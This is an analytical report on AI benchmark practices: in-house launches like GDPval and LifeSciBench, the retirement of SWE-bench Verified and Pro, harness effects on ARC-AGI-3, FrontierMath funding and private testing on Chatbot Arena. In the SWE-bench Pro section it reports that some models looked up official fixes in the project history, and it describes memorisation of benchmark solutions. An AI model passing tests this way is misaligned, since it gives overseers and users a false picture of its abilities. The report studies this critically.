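Mistral's case is also a small hint of selective reporting. It was the only developer in the sample without a published GPQA score, and its model scored lowest, as theory would predict. But the model dates from July 2024 and was the oldest of the eight, so its low rank would be unsurprising anyway.

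### Two launches of in-house benchmarks

Another way to look for favouritism is to check which model came first when a lab launched its own benchmark. OpenAI published detailed papers for two such launches, GDPval in September 2025 and LifeSciBench in June 2026. They make a useful contrast, but they are not a random sample of in-house benchmarks, so they cannot show how often a lab's model comes first on its own test. Both test professional work, and both come from a single company, which had ten of the 36 benchmarks in the 2025 count.

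| | GDPval | LifeSciBench |
|---|---|---|
| Launch date | 25 September 2025 | 17 June 2026 |
| Content | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 750 life-science research tasks |
| Grading | Experts compare unlabelled work | Automated scoring against experts' criteria |
| OpenAI models | GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-Rosalind |
| Rivals' models | Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 |
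| Top model | Claude Opus 4.1 (47.6%) | GPT-Rosalind (36.1%) |
| Best model from the other side | GPT-5 (38.8%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (23.6%) |

The GDPval percentages are the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work at least as good as a human expert's, while the LifeSciBench percentages are the share of tasks on which the model earned at least 70% of the available points.

### GDPval, where OpenAI's model came second

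Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages, such as lawyers, nurses, editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. A typical task requires a document, spreadsheet or presentation and would take an expert about seven hours.

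The published results cover a public subset of 220 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts from the relevant occupation graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders saw the model's work and a human professional's side by side, unlabeled, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Patwardhan and colleagues disclose that the grading was only partly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down, so the direction of any resulting bias is unknown.

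Press reports described GPT-5's result differently. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* called it "a close second" without giving a figure. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gave 38.8%, and described both this and Claude's 47.6% as the share of cases in which the model beat the expert. The paper states that the 47.6% includes ties. Both numbers come from the same chart, so the 38.8% must include ties too.

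A cost table in the paper's appendix gives GPT-5 a "win rate" of 39.0%, and the appendix defines a win as work that graders rated better than the human's. That definition cannot be right for this table, because a rate without ties cannot exceed one that includes them, and the table's figures are higher than the chart's for both GPT-5 (39.0% against 38.8%) and o3 (35.2% against 34.1%). The most likely explanation is that both sets of figures include ties and come from slightly different samples of grades. GPT-5 therefore trailed Claude by about nine points. Later GDPval figures can also differ because the public leaderboard offers the score both with and without ties, as Epoch AI notes.

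OpenAI could have reduced this gap in ways few readers would have questioned. Its researchers wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors, which raised its win rate by five points, but they reported this separately from the main comparison. Including it would have brought GPT-5 to about 44%, still behind Claude. They also ran Claude through Anthropic's own interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, while OpenAI's models had web search, a tool for running code and additional software libraries. The setups therefore differed, but the researchers intended Claude's to show it at its best.

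The mix of tasks also affected the scores. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), PDF, Excel and miscellaneous formats made up more than 80% of the deliverables, and attractive layout probably swayed some graders. A benchmark with more plain text would have suited GPT-5 better. The launch version of *GDPval* hinted at this by describing plain text as "more of a measure of pure textual intelligence", but Patwardhan and colleagues' October 2025 version omits the phrase.

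To build the test, OpenAI used GPT-4o to classify occupational tasks as digital or non-digital, and other OpenAI models to screen the experts' submissions for errors. Using models this way can bias a benchmark, but no OpenAI model came first on this one. The public grading service is a greater concern for future users. It relies on GPT-5, so outsiders who use it to save money are using one competitor's model to grade the others. It also agreed less with human graders when it assessed capable OpenAI models.

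### LifeSciBench, where OpenAI's model came first

OpenAI built LifeSciBench with the company Tacit Labs. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that 173 scientists wrote the tasks, each with a scoring rubric averaging 25 criteria. Another 453 experts, who had not written any tasks, reviewed the benchmark, and in over 96% of their ratings they agreed that the tasks were useful for evaluating models. Such a review can catch unrealistic or badly grounded tasks, but it can't show whether the overall selection suits one lab's model.

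The winning model, GPT-Rosalind, is specialised for life science, while its competitors from Google and xAI are general-purpose models. The two leading general-purpose models were almost level, with average scores of 0.519 for GPT-5.5 and 0.515 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini had the best score outright on 214 of the 750 tasks. OpenAI's clear lead therefore came from entering a specialised model. The result can help a laboratory decide what to buy, but it is weak evidence of which company has the better general-purpose model.

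The LifeSciBench comparison included no Claude model, although Claude had led GDPval nine months earlier. The omission could have an innocent explanation, such as a rival's safety filters refusing so many biology questions that its score would be hard to interpret. Still, first place on LifeSciBench is first place in a comparison that included only two of OpenAI's main competitors.

The timing also suited OpenAI commercially, because it had announced a series of life-science models two months before, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The text of OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), discusses only OpenAI's own models and ends by inviting readers to request access to GPT-Rosalind. The paper is more balanced. It gives the rivals' scores, and Liu and colleagues advise readers to bear in mind that OpenAI both built the benchmark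 and made some of the models.

Outsiders may find this result harder to check than GDPval's. OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for 220 GDPval tasks, but Liu and colleagues say that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit the release of LifeSciBench. The safety concern is reasonable for a benchmark about designing genetic constructs, but a limited release would make readers rely more on the developer's word for the benchmark where its own model won.

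None of this shows that OpenAI designed LifeSciBench to favour GPT-Rosalind, since a specialised model should do well on any good biology test. An independent life-science benchmark that included Claude would help distinguish real skill from the effect of a favourable choice of tasks.

### Why publish a test that a rival wins?

OpenAI's decision to publish GDPval is easier to explain if it wanted an accurate measurement. The choices described above support this, as do the paper's unflattering details. For example, when other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and a misleading test would have been a poor guide for that work. But this internal use doesn't explain why OpenAI published results in which a rival's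 model came first.

OpenAI may also have gained credibility by publishing a result in which it lost, since this gives customers a reason to trust its next in-house result more. The result also brought some unwelcome coverage, such as TechRadar's headline. For this explanation to hold, OpenAI only had to see that suppressing the result would hurt it more than publishing it, and nobody had to plan the defeat.

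To tell candour from a search for credibility, one would have to follow GDPval over time. A lab interested mainly in credibility would cite the benchmark heavily when ahead and drop rivals from the chart when behind. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' later conference poster on *GDPval* gives updated results, with the top model matching or beating experts in roughly 74% of comparisons, and still discusses Claude's strengths. So OpenAI did not abandon the test after losing on it. But one update is compatible with either motive, and a fair test would need several releases in which OpenAI's model trailed.

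A third explanation is that GDPval's main message benefits every lab, whichever lab's model ranks first. The first result in OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), is that the best models are "already approaching" the quality of experts' work. The post adds that models can complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. A company deciding whether to buy AI at all may care more about those claims than about how the models rank.

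The post says that the speed and cost figures leave out human oversight, but it doesn't say how much difference this makes. The paper's appendix gives the numbers. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to complete a task. If the expert tries GPT-5 first, the model takes about 4.5 minutes and checking its work takes 109. In 61% of cases the result is not good enough and the expert does the whole task by hand, which adds 246 minutes when averaged over all tasks. The total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The advertised hundredfold advantage falls to a factor of 1.12 for speed and 1.18 for cost. If the expert keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the factors are 1.39 and 1.63.

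OpenAI also claimed faster progress in the press than in the research paper. Axios quotes the company as saying that improvement was "super-linear" and that "the gains are accelerating", whereas the paper describes it as roughly linear.

The shared message has the most direct support of the three explanations because it appears in OpenAI's public presentation of the results. It does not rule out the other two, and the researchers who designed the grading may have had different aims from the staff who wrote the announcement. But it means the defeat hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Publishing a rival's win is good evidence that a lab did not rig the ranking, but much weaker evidence that the lab had nothing to gain from the test.

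## How labs endorse, retire and re-run shared benchmarks

A lab can influence what readers conclude from another group's benchmark by recommending it, no longer reporting it, or running it with a different harness. OpenAI did all three between 2024 and 2026, mostly with versions of SWE-bench, and explained its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

### How OpenAI came to curate SWE-bench

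Each SWE-bench task begins with a real issue, usually a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the project's developers resolved it, and must write its own solution. Hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. The developers wrote those tests to check their own solution, so a model can fix the bug and still fail. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the test requires an exact warning message, although the issue never mentions a warning.

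OpenAI was using SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but unfair tasks made its models look less capable than they were. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

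GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new version, which could suggest that OpenAI had made the test easier for its own model. Its researchers checked this by comparing tasks of similar difficulty and found that scores rose there too, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. Every other lab could benefit from the same correction, and the benchmark measures an ability that OpenAI's own policy treats as a risk.

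### The first audit: 138 tasks

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) criticizes the benchmark for flawed tests and contamination.

OpenAI looked for flawed tests by running its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selecting the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution could lack, such as a specific function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

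The 59.4% applies to the 138 audited tasks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. This is a lower bound, because nobody audited the other 362. The true share is probably far below 59.4%, because o3 reliably solved those 362 tasks, so their tests must accept at least some solutions. Even 16% is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated.

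OpenAI first noticed the contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI published a striking example from each model but not how often each one did this, so readers can't tell which lab's model benefited most from the contamination.

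Later scores strengthen the suspicion. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led with 95.0% by June 2026. With only 25 failures, it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the missing requirements, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, but an obvious explanation is that it had memorized the original fixes.

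OpenAI recommended replacing Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Pro comes from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta holds a stake. Scale AI's Bing Liu told Tessl that the limitations OpenAI had found in Verified "were core motivations" for building Pro. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified. Pro, like Verified, takes its tasks from the history of existing projects, but OpenAI's announcement did not report any review of whether Pro's tests were fair. OpenAI also named GDPval as a better model for future tests because experts write its tasks privately.

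### The second audit: 731 tasks

OpenAI published that review, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026, by which time the top score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%, withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement.

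The two audits differ too much to show that Pro is about twice as bad as Verified, even though they found 30% of Pro's tasks broken and 16% of Verified's. The first audit looked only at Verified tasks that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests so lax that they accept wrong solutions. The second audit looked for these as well, and the engineers chose lax testing as the main fault in 9.4% of Pro's tasks. It also screened all of Pro, at least automatically, whereas the first audit never examined 362 of Verified's 500 tasks. The strictness of the reviewers also matters a great deal, since people and agents disagreed by 49 tasks after looking at the same 286.

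### Who was ahead when OpenAI changed its advice

Labs that slant evaluation towards their own models would probably drop a benchmark sooner if they had lost first place on it. OpenAI was behind on both benchmarks when it dropped them.

| Benchmark and date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, February 2026 (dropped) | at most 80.2% | 80.9% | 80.6% | – |
| Pro, February 2026 (recommended) | 56.4% | 53.4% | 54.2% | – |
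| Pro, July 2026 (dropped) | 64.6% | 80.3% | 54.2% | 64.7% |

The February figures for Verified come from *SWE-bench Verified* from There's AI For That, whose top six includes no OpenAI model. The February figures for Pro come from AI Stats, except Anthropic's own figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which is quoted in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The July figures come from the launch posts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Labs reported nearly all of these scores themselves, using their own harnesses.

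OpenAI had little to gain from moving from Verified to Pro in February. The leaders on Verified were within a point of one another, and the move took OpenAI from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Ten days later it released GPT-5.4 and reported a score of 57.7% on Pro. Even that lead depended on the harness, the software used to run the models. On Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a standard harness for every model, GPT-5.4 was first in June with 59.1%, and the best Claude model had 51.9%, according to Wombatech. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used a different standard harness and got 50.5% for GPT-5.4 and 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

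The Decoder suggested another possible motive, that a contaminated benchmark inflates the scores of OpenAI's rivals, particularly open-source models. The figures for MiniMax M2.5, an openly available Chinese model, do not support this. It was 0.7 points behind the leader on Verified and one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Pro, so changing benchmarks did not lower its standing.

By July OpenAI was much further behind. The day after the retraction, it launched GPT-5.6, whose flagship version, Sol, scored 64.6% on Pro, against 80% for Claude Fable 5 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.6*, suggested that Fable's lead "may help explain" why OpenAI had published its criticism of Pro the day before.

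Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported that other critics accused OpenAI of a double standard for disowning Pro immediately after Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) gave Grok's score as 64.7% and GPT-5.5's as 58.6%, but SpaceXAI published Grok's score on 8 July, the same day as the retraction. OpenAI could not have commissioned and completed 1,430 reviews, with five engineers each reviewing 286 tasks, in an afternoon, so Grok's score could at most have affected the day of publication. Anthropic's lead is a more plausible reason for OpenAI to want Pro discredited. That lead began in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 77.8%, and Fable 5 extended it in June.

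The GPT-5.6 announcement gives some support to both sides. The table of coding results in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) still includes Pro, on which Sol lost by 15 points. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the loss, it could have used its retraction as an excuse to leave the row out. But the text above the table promotes coding benchmarks on which Sol did better, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, which OpenAI had already featured in its June preview of the model. OpenAI's September launch page for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, has no row for Pro, as one would expect after the retraction, whatever OpenAI's reason for retracting.

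### The case that the flaws were the reason

Outsiders criticised Pro before OpenAI did. In May 2026 the startup Datacurve took 30 random tasks from the benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each three times, and used an AI judge to decide whether the solutions worked. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones.

Datacurve also found that Pro's test environment contained each project's full history, including the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the answer there in more than 12% of the runs reviewed, and these runs accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. If the same share applied to Opus 4.7's published score of 64.3%, removing those passes would leave about 53%, below GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because the model might have solved some of the tasks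 anyway, and Anthropic may have blocked access to the history in its own runs. CAIS blocked access in its version of the benchmark, and Opus 4.6 still beat GPT-5.4 there.

Datacurve had an interest in finding fault with Pro because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, on which GPT-5.5 came first with 70%, 16 points ahead of the best Claude model. Datacurve also reviewed only roughly 90 runs per model. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis reached a similar view of Pro and replaced it with DeepSWE in mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm switched because some models had copied the solutions from the project history. The change lifted GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, from 65 to 76 points on the firm's coding index, one point behind Fable 5. Artificial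 Analysis has since dropped DeepSWE, which is not among the three tests listed in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

OpenAI therefore made this criticism later than others had, and the convenient timing of its audit does not make the audit wrong. Even when the flaws are real, though, timing can be evidence of which benchmarks a lab chooses to examine, and when. OpenAI recommended Pro while its own models were ahead, without reporting that it had checked whether the tests were fair. It published such a check after it had fallen 15 points behind. A lab that was equally careful whether ahead or behind would have audited Pro before recommending it.

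This sequence could also have happened without any wish to hurt Anthropic. A jump from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is a good reason to inspect a benchmark, and by the time scores have risen that far, some lab will be well ahead. The closeness to a launch is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because OpenAI released a major model about every seven weeks between November 2025 and July 2026, and labs have to decide which scores to publish when they launch a model. Two retirements are too few to tell these explanations apart.

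It would help to know when OpenAI commissioned the second audit. If it did so before Anthropic took its large lead in April, the charge of retaliation would fail. It would also help to know how the models scored on the 445 tasks that the automated filter did not flag. Fable 5 passed about 113 more tasks than Sol did. If it kept a similar lead on the unflagged tasks, the flaws would not explain Sol's defeat, though they would still be a good reason to retire the benchmark.

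### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness can alter a result much more quickly than changing the benchmark can. ARC-AGI-3, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal itself. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize runs every model with the same minimal harness.

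OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traced much of the problem to two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes, so Sol had to interpret the game afresh every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off (compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output.

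Five weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize tested it both ways on unpublished games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best scores were 62.7% with its own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The higher score cost about $19,000 to obtain, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. With OpenAI's settings, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

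OpenAI advertised Astra's score of 99.9%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that score in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both of which came from ARC Prize's harness. A footnote explains that Astra used OpenAI's harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Many readers missed the footnote. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

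| Model | ARC Prize's harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's) |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 99.9% (OpenAI's) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (Strands) |

Astra easily beat both other models under ARC Prize's conditions, but OpenAI needed its own harness to claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Mixing results from the two setups also widened Astra's apparent improvement over Sol from 55 points to 92. OpenAI had already measured Sol with the new settings on the public games and could have printed that result too.

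The comparison with Anthropic's model is even less reliable. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 completed every level with it. That harness may help a model more than OpenAI's two settings do, so the last row of the table is not a strict comparison. Still, the result suggests that most of the 70-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on OpenAI's page could disappear if both models had suitable software.

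ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that a shared, neutral interface makes models from different companies comparable. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep. OpenAI's settings preserve reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out how a model succeeded.

OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a setup few customers would use. This is a good argument for someone deciding whether to buy Astra, but it holds for someone comparing labs only if every model gets equivalent treatment. OpenAI also advises people comparing models to rely on evaluations that use its recommended settings, which amounts to proposing an evaluation standard. The Opus 5 result suggests that rivals could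 gain from such a standard too, if they can use their own versions of these features. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

### Figures that changed after the launch

Some of the other numbers on Astra's launch page changed within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% by 5:20 p.m., and OpenAI later restored the 4.2%. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Scores on that tier move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies roughly 41 problems, so the initial drop amounts to only four problems.

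The Next Web thought the changes mostly favoured Astra, but the ones it listed were more mixed. The lower hallucination rate and the lower score for Fable 5.1 helped Astra. But two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark went up, and Sol's score on a security test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over Sol look smaller. OpenAI told Fortune it might reverse the change to Sol's score, because it came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy.

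The ARC-AGI-3 figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch to 99.9% in the published version. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result for Astra at maximum reasoning effort, and the second matches its result at "high" effort. OpenAI says on its page that it reports each model's best score at any effort level, so this change at least follows a stated rule.

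OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had corrected the page to give its best estimates. This variation biases the reported score if a lab re-runs a test and keeps the result it prefers. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five runs is on average about 2.3 points too high. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this kind of re-running "benchmaxxing". They also noted that OpenAI's technical document for Astra does not give the number of items in the hallucination test, so outsiders cannot judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% could be due to chance.

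Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies training and evaluation data, gave Fortune a more charitable explanation. He said labs are often still settling the model version, harness and grading in the last hours before a launch, so scores routinely change. Chen proposed that a company revising a published score should have to state what it changed. This would let readers tell whether the company had corrected a grading error or repeatedly rerun the test.

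## Paid-for benchmarks and privileged access

Readers of a launch page know that the lab chose the figures on it. They are less likely to know when a lab paid for a benchmark that carries an outside organization's name, or had better access to it than its rivals. Two such cases are well documented. OpenAI commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath without the public knowing, and several labs tested unreleased models on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and kept most of the scores private.

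### What OpenAI got for its money

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished, very hard problems written by mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than a quarter of them. Epoch updated its paper at the same time to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It published those terms in January 2025, after complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. The terms gave the parties very different access:

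| | OpenAI | Epoch AI | Other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statements | All 300 | All 300 | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Solutions | 250 | All 300 | Only with OpenAI's written permission |
| Testing | Could test its own models at any time | Could test any model and publish the result | Had to rely on Epoch's tests |

The 50 problems with secret solutions are a weaker held-out set than usual, because OpenAI still receives the problem statements and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch was still finalising this set in January, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score in December.

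Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. Epoch told some of them, without naming the company, but many did not know. Some might have refused to contribute if they had known a lab would own their problems.

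The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, though outsiders would still have struggled to check whether OpenAI kept it. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could run each experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raised the score. Its rivals had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models.

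The record therefore establishes undisclosed funding and privileged access, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. In January 2025 Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the December launch that o3 had scored over 25% and that every model then available scored less than 2%. He said o3's score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computation on each problem. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The article describes OpenAI's figure as probably an upper bound from a version with more computing power.

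Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computation or a different selection of problems. The November 2024 version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and Epoch's test used 290. At those sample sizes, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap.

The harness and the amount of computation could easily explain the difference in scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives two figures for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in January 2025. It solved 20% of the problems when it had eight tries at each, and 32% when it could use Python. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o3-mini even ranked above o3 in Epoch's own tests, and that the newer o4-mini led with 15–19%.

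Epoch's low score for o3 is also evidence against the most serious suspicion, that the model had memorised FrontierMath solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%. This evidence applies only to the released model, which was not the one OpenAI tested in December. It also doesn't rule out subtler help, such as OpenAI choosing between versions of o3 by their FrontierMath scores.

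Comparing a model's results on the 250 problems with its results on the 50 would be a more direct test. But for a model that solves half the problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so the comparison could reliably detect the effect of OpenAI's access only if it raised the model's score by about 15 points or more.

Epoch published a result that embarrassed OpenAI even though OpenAI had paid it, and their contract explicitly allowed this. That permission matters a great deal for judging the arrangement, because if OpenAI had been able to block publication, the public would have seen only OpenAI's 25% figure.

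OpenAI later also commissioned harder problems. By January 2026 the benchmark had 350 problems, and Our World in Data noted that OpenAI had exclusive access to some of them. When the hardest tier was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

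By then, privileged access could explain little of the result. Astra missed only one problem in the tier, so it missed at most one problem whose solution OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI's launch page listed a score of 83% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had no such access. Early access may still have helped OpenAI improve its models sooner.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the leaderboard of user votes that Raman and colleagues studied under the name LM Arena. It turns votes between pairs of anonymous models into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors who have not all met each other. Each AI model has a strength π, and the probability that model i beats model j is:

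P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The leaderboard rates each model's strength in points, much like a chess rating. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited LMArena's leaderboard with data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Its best-known finding is that LMArena let labs enter unreleased models under code names, see the results and withdraw the models without publishing a score.

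The researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They used the answers to attribute 27 private models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private models from academic groups. The counts are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong answer about who made them. However, LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 for Meta in its published reply, although it disputed many of the paper's other claims.

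The evidence for other labs over a longer period is weaker. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that a lab could hardly do this without testing several versions in parallel. That is plausible, but the dates alone do not show how many versions the labs tested.

Private testing has legitimate uses. A lab usually finishes development with several candidate models that have different strengths, and users' votes can help it choose. LMArena defended the practice by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing because a lab can see all its private scores and then release the model that scored best.

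Meta went further with Llama 4 by entering a customised model on the leaderboard, optimised for human preference, that differed from the version people could download. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" and promised to update its policies (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is the clearest case of a misleading entry on the leaderboard, and the entry was misleading regardless of the number of private models.

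### How much the best of several scores exaggerates

Suppose a lab tests N equally good models, and each score equals the true quality plus a random error. The errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. One model's error is below xσ with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the errors are independent, all N are below xσ with probability Φ(x)ᴺ.

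For ten models, this probability reaches one half at x = 1.5, since Φ(1.5) is 0.933 and 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. So the best of ten scores is as likely as not to be at least 1.5σ too high. To find the average rather than the median, one weights each value of x by the probability density of the maximum, where φ is the normal density:

expected excess = σ × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

For N = 10 the integral is 1.54, so a lab that reports the best score from ten equally good models will overstate the model's quality by about 1.54σ on average, even though every score is genuine.

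σ falls as the number of votes increases. Between evenly matched models, the win rate after n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, and one percentage point of win rate equals about seven points on the leaderboard. This makes σ about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000, ignoring ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' scores.

| Equal models tested | Excess in units of σ | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,000 votes each |
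|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
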